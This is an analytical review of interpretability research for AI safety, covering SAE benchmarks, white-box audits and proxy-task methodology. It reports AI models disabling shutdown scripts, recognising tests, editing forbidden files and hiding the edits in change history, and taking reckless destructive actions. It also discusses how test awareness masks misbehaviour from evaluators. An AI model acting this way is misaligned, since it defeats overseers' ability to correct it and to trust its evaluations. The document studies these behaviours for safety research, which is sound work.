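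Their best evidence comes from a method they had published earlier in 2025. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. For a set of news headlines, they selected the SAE units that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe each one. These descriptions served as hypotheses about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modeling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. It also did better than the same procedure without the SAE.

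This is a proper comparison with baselines, but it concerns readers' habits rather than a model's faults. An engineer could adapt it by replacing engagement with a record of whether the model failed on each prompt. The SAE might then show what the failures have in common, though someone would first need to observe enough of them.

Peng and colleagues' other main example is research at Anthropic by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model produces its answers. When the model had finished the first line of a couplet, units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. This suggested that the model chooses a rhyme before writing the second line, and further experiments supported this. The discovery is surprising, but it isn't a failure that anyone needs to fix, and Peng and colleagues don't mention any comparison with another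 method.

The distinction fits the negative results on detection and steering well, but AuditBench is a problem for it. White-box tools did much worse there than scaffolded black-box ones, even though the agent was looking for an unknown behavior. This may be because SAEs provide too many concepts, and someone has to choose among them. The headline study used engagement to choose, and the reward-model study used the score. An auditor with no such measurement has to recognize unaided that a unit for programming problems is a sign of cheating. So the evidence supports only the narrower claim that SAEs are good at discovering concepts when there is a measured outcome to rank them by.

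The other half of the distinction, that SAEs are less suited to acting on known concepts, isn't absolute either. SAEs with better-chosen units nearly matched efficient fine-tuning at steering. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that new methods could make SAEs more competitive at such tasks. For the version published at ICML in 2026, they removed "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title and wrote only that SAEs "may be less effective" for that purpose.

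In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda (2025) described the same pattern, though he gave no figures. He said SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but lost to steering vectors and linear probes when the team already knew the concept. In an online discussion of the team's negative results, another researcher compared SAEs to clustering, which is helpful for a first look at unfamiliar data but usually worse than a supervised method once there is a hypothesis. That researcher was unsure whether SAEs were better than black-box methods even for the first look.

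### How much of the value is in unknown problems

If SAEs are mainly good for discovery, their importance depends on how much of interpretability's value comes from discovery. In the same discussion, one of the researchers behind SHIFT estimated this share at about 35%, and suspected that Nanda and a colleague would put it near 100%.

He thought most of the value lay in problems that developers can describe but can't isolate with data. For example, a model might tell people what it represents as true, or it might tell them what they already believe. Both policies give the same answer when the person is right, and when the person is wrong, the developers may be wrong too. The developers can then suspect that the model follows the second policy but can't label examples of it. An interpretability tool might distinguish the two policies by showing what the answer depends on inside the model.

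Another participant doubted that this would come up in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. For example, developers could ask questions with known answers while pretending to believe something false. It is uncertain whether a model would treat these questions like the ones its developers can't answer, and this is the main disagreement between the two sides.

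The 35% figure is one person's judgment, with no calculation behind it, but it affects which experiments are worth running. Yield is the right measure for someone who thinks nearly all the value is in unknown problems. Someone who agrees with the lower estimate would also want tasks where the suspected fault is known to everyone but can't be labeled. The gender-bias experiment with SHIFT was meant to be such a task, but SHIFT's developer conceded that the success of deleting words made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks.

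### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

AI companies have begun using interpretability tools on models they are about to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release.

Sonnet 4.5's test results were suspiciously good. One set of tests gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but over 80% of its answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Such remarks had become more common during training. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognizing tests. People could therefore suspect from the model's behavior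 alone that recognizing tests had improved its results.

Anthropic's researchers also trained an SAE and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On the invented scenarios, a unit for fake or suspicious content showed the largest increase in activity. This was further evidence for the suspicion, and it came from the model's processing of the prompts, before it wrote anything.

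The researchers couldn't tell from the model's remarks whether recognizing a test also affected its behavior when it didn't mention the test. To find out, they collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten came from SAE units. Each of the other four was the difference in activations between two short prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI talking with a user. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction while it worked through the scenarios.

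All 14 directions reduced the number of remarks about tests. Some also increased harmful behavior, from zero to at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering at the same strength with ten randomly chosen SAE units caused no harmful behavior, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the increase. In one scenario, the model had refused to delete incriminating files and hadn't mentioned a test. When the researchers steered it away from the testing direction, it deleted them.

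The size of the effect is uncertain. With 100 scenarios, 8 or 9 harmful responses are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to overstate the effect. Harmful behavior also rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, so most of the newer model's improvement seems to have been real. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, and that the directions might include something related to ethics as well as testing.

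This was therefore mainly a confirmation, but it was valuable because it gave a rough estimate of something that reading the model's answers couldn't measure. The black-box alternative is to make the scenarios more realistic until the model stops remarking that they look like tests, and see whether it behaves worse. This avoids disturbing the model's activations, but it takes a lot of work and can't rule out that the model still recognizes the test without saying so. The estimate would be more convincing if both methods gave similar results.

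Nanda cites the case as a good example of useful interpretability. He says that subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked, while attempts at a near-complete understanding of the model contributed nothing. This slightly oversimplifies the evidence. In a separate set of automated audits, two directions increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and one was the SAE unit for fake or suspicious content, while the other came from a pair of prompts. But he is right that the successful methods were simple. None of them required an explanation of how the model recognizes a test, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet have one.

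### Interpretability in the system cards of 2026

White-box analysis has since become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards. The company now monitors activations during training, across a very large number of transcripts, for preset concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and distress. This monitoring can find new instances of a known problem, but not a kind of problem that nobody listed in advance.

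Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines cases in which early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing. In one, according to the blog kenhuangus, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the software's change history to hide the edits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that the interpretability tools revealed features related to concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion. The blog says this analysis "confirmed what the behavior implied", which seems right, since anyone who read the record of the model's actions could see that it had hidden its edits.

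Such a confirmation can still matter, because developers should respond differently to a confused model than to one that is hiding something. How much it should change their minds depends on how often the same features are active when the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that the model was deliberately concealing its edits. If the features are active in 80% of cases of deliberate concealment and 10% of other cases, seeing them raises the probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If they are active in 60% of other cases, perhaps because they respond to any text about hiding things, the probability rises only to about 57%.

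The cards for later models contain similar findings. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. These actions were visible without looking inside the model, but interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware they were transgressive. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use. This wasn't a surprise, because the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. The distinction appeared to have a modest effect on its behavior so far.

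A better candidate for a discovery is unspoken awareness of graders in training transcripts, which the Mythos Preview card discusses. If a model takes account of how a program will grade its work and never says so, a reader of the transcript may find no sign of it. Earlier work on unspoken awareness of tests had already made the general idea familiar, so the discovery would be that it happened in particular transcripts.

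Outsiders can't easily tell what a company's researchers suspected before they looked at the activations. To make its claims easier to check, a company could record its suspicions, with dates, before the white-box team begins, and have a separate red team examine the same model with the same budget. The card could then list the failures that only the white-box team found.

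## Proxy tasks as a guide for research

Nanda's praise for the Sonnet 4.5 audit was part of a larger argument about how researchers should choose and check their projects. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) say they now work on whatever would most help things go well with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They choose problems that suit their skills and measure progress with proxy tasks, which can be measured today and stand in for goals that nobody can measure yet.

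They give two main reasons for the change. First, models had begun to do things like recognize tests and cheat, so researchers could study behaviors that had been mostly theoretical. Second, progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed them. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first trying to reconstruct activations more accurately. But they couldn't say what a lower reconstruction error would allow anyone to do, and Nanda said he learned little in those months. They learned more from their failed attempt to detect harmful requests with SAEs.

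### From a distant goal to a task for today

A project usually starts with a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are tested. Nobody can measure progress on this goal directly because those models don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, such as suppressing a current model's awareness that it is being tested. They check the proxy by asking whether success on it would make them more confident of progress toward the goal. By this standard, reconstructing activations more accurately is a poor proxy.

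Researchers then try the simplest methods that might work, such as changing the prompt, prefilling the model's answer, training a probe, steering, and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Nanda and colleagues recommend spending a few days on these before trying anything elaborate. If the simple methods fail, researchers should find out why, improve them, and compare any new method with them.

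This preference for simplicity is practical. Every extra component adds settings to tune and places for bugs, and a complicated method may be too awkward to run on a company's largest models. The team would welcome a complicated method, including one from reverse-engineering, if it worked better on an important proxy task.

The procedure makes most sense for people who want their work to help with AGI within about ten years. The team gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Someone who studies networks out of scientific interest needs a North Star less, though the team thinks they should still test their ideas on objective tasks.

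### Models that disabled their own shutdown

The team's work on shutdown resistance followed the whole procedure. The long-term goal was to learn to distinguish a model with bad aims from one that has misunderstood its instructions. Developers will need to make this distinction if a future model does something alarming.

The researchers used a strange behavior of current models as a proxy. A model solves math problems in a computer terminal and runs a command to get each new one. Its instructions include a warning that requesting the next problem will trigger a shutdown before it has finished them all. The model can find the script that performs the shutdown, and sometimes disables it. Some models do this even when the prompt includes "please let us shut you down".

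White-box methods would have taken substantial resources to use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers first read its chain of thought. Gemini appeared to be confused by conflicting instructions to do math and to allow a shutdown, and it sometimes put the math first. If confusion was the cause, telling Gemini which instruction mattered more should solve the problem. The researchers added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority. Gemini then complied every time, and they investigated no further.

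This is good evidence for confusion, but a model with a mild preference for continuing might also comply with a firmer order. A prompt that repeats the shutdown request just as forcefully, without ranking it above the math, would help test this. If Gemini complied with that too, the conflict between instructions might not have been the cause. The explanation also may not apply to every model. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Nanda and colleagues, who couldn't examine those models, guessed that a model specialized in coding might treat the script as a puzzle.

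### How this differs from Casper's test

Casper would presumably approve of the shutdown investigation, since the researchers solved the problem without a sophisticated tool, much as Bob did in Casper's parable. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind list Casper among those who made similar arguments earlier. But Casper uses practical tasks mainly to judge tools. The DeepMind team also judges tools this way, but values the tasks mostly as feedback on whether researchers have understood something.

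This allows a wider range of tests. When a project aims to explain a phenomenon, its proxy task can be any prediction that follows from the explanation and could turn out wrong. For example, if refusals depend on a single direction in a model's activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. In Casper's five tiers, successfully making such a prediction may count only as basic science. The team considers comparison with baselines crucial when researchers claim a better method, but less important when they claim an explanation.

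The team also doesn't consider its approach applied interpretability, where solving a current problem such as misuse is itself the aim. Barez and colleagues, who list pragmatic interpretability as one of six research programs in their survey, note that a proxy task doesn't have to be useful on deployed systems. It does need a connection to a goal that matters, because a correct prediction can still be unimportant.

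### Curiosity with a deadline

The team also supports projects that begin with exploration rather than a task, provided that researchers start somewhere promising, such as the reasoning of current models or a real case of deception. They should explore for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that can test what they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once, but should otherwise move on.

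The test should also involve more than interpretability concepts. Showing that an SAE unit affects the model and seems to represent awareness of tests is weaker evidence than showing that a direction built from prompts about tests makes the model blackmail people more often.

One project the team supervised compared a reasoning model, which had learned to work through problems at length, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model could reconsider fairly well. They guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

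In a test of this explanation, the base model wrote the solutions while the reasoning model only decided when to steer it toward reconsidering. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It has little practical value because running it requires the reasoning model anyway, but its success supports the explanation because the experiment could have failed.

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which steered Sonnet 4.5, explores more freely. The team finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. In one project, the researchers started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations associated with the model's assistant persona, which led to objective tests, such as whether strengthening it makes a model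 harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended this project. Nanda and colleagues attribute the Anthropic team's success partly to good judgment and partly to early access to new models, and expect that many readers lack these advantages. Leo Gao and David Bau have since published defenses of ambitious and curiosity-driven research in response to the DeepMind team.

### When a proxy drifts from its goal

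Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

Some of this drift follows from simple statistics. Suppose each method's score on a proxy task is P = G + E, where G is its real value for the goal and E is the effect of the task's quirks. If G and E vary independently across methods, with normal distributions centered on zero, the expected real value of a method that scores P is

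E[G | P] = P × var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

If quirks of the proxy task make scores vary as much as the methods' real value does, only half of the winner's advantage is real on average. It still makes sense to choose the method with the highest score. The risk of being misled is greater when researchers keep adjusting a method to raise its score, because they may find it easier to exploit the quirks than to solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar when they trained NLAs for too long.

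The team advises researchers to look for ways their proxy could mislead them, test their methods on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. But if nobody can measure the goal, researchers can't directly check whether a proxy still tracks it. A partial solution would be to keep a second proxy task for the same goal and never tune a method on it. If a method's score rises only on the first task, the method is probably exploiting that task's quirks. This wouldn't reveal flaws that both tasks share, such as their reliance on current models.

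It also matters which number researchers try to improve. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested and measured how often it misbehaved. Nanda and colleagues point out that optimizing that rate would have been "actively bad". A search for the direction that caused the most misbehavior could have found one that makes models misbehave directly, rather than one that suppresses test awareness.

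Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the objection more precise in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. In the shutdown case, confusion and a mild preference for continuing could both explain why Gemini complied with the clearer prompt. If a future model had that preference, clearer instructions might not be enough to make it comply.

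They want researchers to state the assumptions under which a finding should carry over to new situations. For instance, one method they discuss can separate a text's sentiment from its topic only if the training data contains cases where one changes without the other. Knowing this helps an engineer predict when the method will fail. But someone still has to judge whether the assumptions will hold for models that don't exist yet, and experiments on current models are among the few sources of evidence. So their proposal is better as a guide to choosing proxy tasks than as an alternative to them.

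### Whether scores crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two measures of success, whether researchers learned something real about a model and whether they improved a result such as the rate of deception. It warns that the second could displace the first because improvements in a number are easier to show. Researchers would take on the extra burden of working with a model's internals while competing against people who don't, and they would drop work that taught them something but didn't beat the baselines.

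This competition seems fair for tools, because anyone who uses the tool will have to spend the same resources. When someone offers an explanation, the DeepMind team asks mainly for a successful prediction. A proxy task can also test understanding, as in Anthropic's game of finding a model's hidden objective. In principle, then, the team's procedure can evaluate both tools and explanations.

The team's account gives the essay some support. Nanda and colleagues think interpretability's contributions to safety are mostly methods, because insights about current models may not apply to future ones. One group they supervised found SAE units that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing. Steering with these units could make the model invent facts or claim not to know simple ones. The team values this result more as evidence that SAEs can lead to discoveries than as an insight into why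 models invent facts. It also classifies the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as control rather than interpretability. If most valuable projects produce methods, then in practice comparisons with baselines will decide whether most projects succeed.

But relaxing the demand for tests wouldn't necessarily produce more understanding. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives an example from a small language model, where earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token. In a test on 150 texts, the component attended most to that token in only 42% of cases.

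### Whether the tasks are too easy

Simple methods may be doing better because current models do little to resist them. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that prefilling works because today's models don't watch for it, and predicted that it would work less well on more capable models. The reader suggested testing this now by telling a model about prefilling, or training it on documents about the technique, and then seeing which methods still reveal the information it is hiding.

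The team replied that an artificially trained model is fine for testing something specific, but real behavior is a better proxy when it is available. It also doubted that freely exploring an artificial model would teach researchers much about future systems. The reader mostly agreed about exploration but still thought people developing methods should work more with artificial models. The reader's view seems right for concealment, because a developer who waits for a deployed model to hide something well may never notice when it does.

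The team makes some tasks artificially harder. To imitate a future model whose work people can't evaluate, researchers can let only a weaker model read a current model's outputs. For other problems, the team prefers to wait. For example, it considers detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words very important, but thinks it is too uncertain what such models will be like to study them productively. Waiting may be sensible for one team, but if every team waits, the methods may not be ready when the models arrive.

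The worry that proxy tasks are too easy is a good reason to build harder ones, but harder tasks won't necessarily favor complicated methods. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped less on the models with stronger concealment training.

### Training AI assistants to interpret models

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a post by a researcher behind one such system, tries to combine measurable tasks with deep understanding. It proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it could do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure. The assistant might have to predict the effect of changing an activation, or find the neurons whose removal would switch off a behavior. Developers would train it on a lot of data and design it so that people could extract what it had learned.

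Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an early version for Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder reads Llama's activations a at each token and computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b).

Here W_enc and W_emb are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of learned constants. The expression in parentheses produces 32,768 numbers, one for each candidate concept, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest to zero. A decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives the result and a question about Llama. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

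The researchers first trained both parts on web text. The decoder had to predict 16 tokens from the encoded activations for the 16 tokens before them. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

The system could sometimes reveal things that Llama did not report. In one test, the researchers disguised dangerous requests as part of a dream and asked what the assistant was thinking about. The decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%. In another test, they asked Llama for very large prime numbers and gave it each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often, especially without the 16-concept limit.

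This approach is still subject to Goodhart's law and probably makes the problem worse, since training automatically searches for any way to improve the score. When trained on web text, the decoder could do well by recovering the earlier words from the activations and continuing the passage, without learning much about how Llama processes those words. Predicting the effects of interventions, as the post suggests, would be harder to fake because the answers depend on what happens inside the network.

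The approach also only partly avoids the tension between scores and understanding. The post expresses the hope that a large enough assistant would understand the model completely, but people would see only what passes through the short list of concepts. On the most complicated jailbreak, removing the limit on the list more than tripled the system's success, so the readable list had left out much of what the decoder needed.

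Even the readable part can be hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder about Llama's refusals, it cited legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description mentioned legal contexts was among the most active for 48 of 50 harmful prompts, but the description also mentioned periods and future events. The researchers concede that it is difficult to test directly why a model refused.

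The tests may also have been too easy. The secret hint was in the user's message, so a stronger language model could probably have found it by reading the conversation. Huang and colleagues compared their system with Llama's own answers and with LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the activations without a list of concepts. These comparisons show that Llama's activations contain information it doesn't report, but not that an auditor needs the activations to discover it. AuditBench did compare a related tool, the activation oracle, with strong black-box methods, and the scaffolded black-box methods performed better overall.

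The main attraction of end-to-end training is that it should improve with more data and compute. Huang and colleagues found that the decoder improved with more data, but the concepts' scores on interpretability measures began to level off above about 100 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active units eventually overtook their encoder on these measures.

The post also suggests rewarding an assistant when its answers help people perform better. If the task were to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, a persuasive but false explanation would usually lower people's scores, so their scores would be a much better target than predicting text. Human predictions are expensive, so the post proposes that another language model could stand in for the people. Someone would then have to check whether explanations that help the language model also help people.

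## Whether useful results come later from basic research

The tests described so far measure what interpretability tools can do now. Many researchers accept the disappointing results but reply that useful ones will come once the basic research is further along. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, write that the field has to solve many open problems before it can deliver many of its practical benefits. This reply can mean quite different things, some of which are much easier to test than others.

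### Uses nobody could foresee

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) examined 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks of advanced AI and rejected most of them. He argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In his view, interpretability researchers had mostly explained already known phenomena. For example, ordinary measurements during training had shown that language models suddenly become able to copy sequences, and interpretability added only that induction heads appear at the same time.

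He also doubted that the tools would catch a deceptive model. He cited a ranking of interpretability methods with eight levels, where only the top two would help against deception, and thought the field had reached the second-lowest. Even a complete list of a model's concepts wouldn't show whether the model was safe, because a unit that recognizes guns doesn't make a model dangerous, and parts that each look harmless can combine into a deceptive whole.

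Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He wrote that breakthroughs create possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, and asked readers to picture someone listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo justifying astronomy by its practical value. Galileo is an awkward example, because he did propose using the moons of Jupiter, which he had discovered, to find longitude at sea. But the point about electricity seems right, since nobody who studied static sparks in 1700 could have predicted the telephone.

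Segerie answered that the argument "proves too much" because it would justify almost any research, so it can't help anyone choose between interpretability and something else. Ngo then said that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality, and he thought interpretability met this description. He also called it the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

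This argument is better than the one about electricity, and it is the kind Segerie had asked for, because it depends on what interpretability is like. It can also be disputed on those terms. Another reader thought that a mathematical theory of training would lead more directly to the same understanding, with interpretability used to collect the cases the theory fails to explain. Ngo doubted that such theories could connect what happens in a network to the structure of the real world. Both were defending basic research, so the claim that no one can foresee its uses couldn't settle which kind deserved more people.

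Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs and steering, but he stood by his view of the community's priorities. The comparisons of SAEs with probes and prompts give that optimism only limited support.

### Remembering only the winners

Potts reminds discouraged colleagues that people considered number theory irrelevant until it became the basis of modern encryption, and thought the same of theoretical physics until the atomic bomb. Other researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He concludes that judging individual claims is wiser than dismissing a whole area.

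That is good advice, but the list is poor evidence that interpretability will prove useful. Number theory is on it because it turned out to be useful, and hardly anyone compiles lists of subjects that stayed useless. If 20 apparently useless fields turned out to be valuable, an author could write the same list whether those 20 came from 40 such fields or 2,000.

A better method is to start with a large body of research and see how much of it led to something useful. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four steps long. In the other direction, 61% of patents connected to an earlier article. So research that looks remote from any application often has some link to one. But the link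 may be slight, because an article counts as connected if a patent cites a paper that cites a paper that cites it, even if the inventor never heard of the article and would have had the same idea without it.

*Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) used a much stricter test. It tracked 101 articles published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, all of which explicitly claimed that their findings held promise for a new treatment or a new way to prevent disease. By late 2002, 27 had led to a published randomized trial and 19 to a trial with a favorable result. Five had led to a licensed use, and doctors were using only one of those extensively.

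Interpretability researchers shouldn't expect the same delay, because language models don't need clinical trials. Researchers published promising results for SAEs on language models in 2023, and by early 2025 they had compared SAEs with probes on more than a hundred tasks. The low success rate is more worrying, because about 95% of the medical findings had not led to a licensed use after two decades, even though their discoverers already had a use in mind.

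A bet with low odds can still be good if the payoff is large, but for AI safety the payoff also has to arrive in time. The expected benefit is roughly

P(it works) × P(it works in time, if it works at all) × benefit.

With invented figures of 5% and 30%, a funder would expect 1.5% of the full benefit. This could still exceed the expected benefit of a safer project if the full benefit is large enough. Ngo's argument provides no basis for choosing the figures, so the funder has to get them elsewhere.

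### Gao's case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work and gives two practical reasons for pursuing it, rather than relying on unforeseeable uses.

One of Gao's arguments is that understanding a model makes it much easier to find out what is going wrong. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which displays the program's internal state, may suddenly notice several false assumptions. Gao expects the same advantage when two explanations predict similar behavior, for instance when a model may be scheming.

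His other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Developers who know why their safety method works are more likely to notice that it will fail on a new kind of model.

The debugger is a good analogy for tools that show part of a system well, but a less clear one for complete understanding. Programmers use debuggers on programs with millions of lines, most of which they have never read. One of Gao's readers questioned whether complete understanding was a coherent aim, since no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. Answering one narrow question wouldn't avoid the problem, because a person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. This is hard in practice because some components take over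 when researchers disable others, and some counteract the rest. The same reader still liked most of the research and thought much of it was more likely than other approaches to carry over to future systems.

Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible. He defends pursuing it as a large bet with a large potential payoff, and cites recent progress as evidence that it isn't hopeless.

### Circuits small enough to draw

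He is referring mostly to his own team's progress. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do each task while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

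The circuit that closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. When the model reads the opening mark, an early layer computes two numbers. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, a later part of the network uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to determine the closing mark.

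Gao compares this with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained how a small language model decides which of two people to name next. That circuit had more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each), and it left out the feed-forward parts of the network. Gao says that half a dozen channels and neurons now suffice for behaviors of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be understandable, while the earlier researchers explained a model that already existed. That difference matters a lot to anyone who needs to understand an existing model.

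The best evidence that the explanations are true comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It doesn't exactly count open brackets. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, which in simplified form gives

m = k / n,

where k is the number of open brackets and n the number of tokens. If m exceeds a threshold, the model closes two lists. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the threshold is 0.1. A nested list with two open brackets passes after 15 tokens, since 2/15 ≈ 0.13, but fails after 40, since 2/40 = 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would make it treat a flat list as nested. Both predictions were correct. The problem with long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had trained to be sparse.

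Segerie had complained that interpretability explains failures only after people have found them, but in this case the explanation came first. The result also supports Gao's hope that knowledge from one kind of model will apply to another. Its practical value is modest, because someone who tested the model on lists of different lengths would have found the same weakness, and the researchers didn't make that comparison.

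Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and they expect that sparse models will never match the leading models. Nobody yet knows how to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The researchers interpreted three circuits in detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations. Changing the type of quotation mark represented in a sparse model then changed the dense model's output too, but a similar experiment with a different task had a weaker effect.

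A fairer test is to pick parts of a network at random. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They then tested each rule on text that hadn't been used to write it. They set the weight to zero and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undid at least 75% of that increase, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undid at most 25%.

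By their strictest count, 15% of the weights in the sparse model from Gao's team passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on different data. In a better-matched pair, with the same design and training stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. So sparsity helps with weights that nobody picked for their clarity, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation. Such a rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

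### A plan or a rough idea

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Casper asked why interpretability hadn't produced more helpful tools if its purpose was to make advanced AI safe. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, replied in a comment on the post that the answer depends on why the tools are missing.

The researchers may have a clear, well-argued plan that needs components nobody has built yet. Greenblatt wouldn't be particularly worried then, because the plan accounts for the lack of tools and should make it obvious if the work goes off course. Or they may have only a rough idea that this kind of research has to help, which he thought was very common among people working on interpretability for safety. Pursuing such an idea isn't necessarily a mistake, but it can waste a lot of resources, and it is hard to tell whether the work is going well. Some people also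 do the research for other reasons, such as enjoyment or pay.

When Casper asked for an example of a clear plan, Nanda and another reader suggested Anthropic's work on superposition. Researchers couldn't trace computations through a language model while its neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they had to separate the concepts first.

SAEs were that plan's missing component, and a closely related method helped researchers trace how a model plans its rhymes. But SAEs mostly did worse than simpler methods at detection and steering, and in tests on artificial data they recovered few of the true features. The plan hasn't succeeded, but the results support Greenblatt's distinction, because critics can identify which step fell short.

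Gao's program begins with a plan, but the rest is closer to a rough idea. He has a sequence of models in mind, in which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He also suggests applying sparse circuits to one narrow part of an existing model's behavior, which could matter for safety if that part were deception. These are reasonable next steps, but he doesn't say how the later ones would get researchers to a leading model that costs far more to train.

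### Whether crude versions should already help

One of the researchers behind SHIFT doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than vague, approximate interpretability. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, crude interpretability should be useful already.

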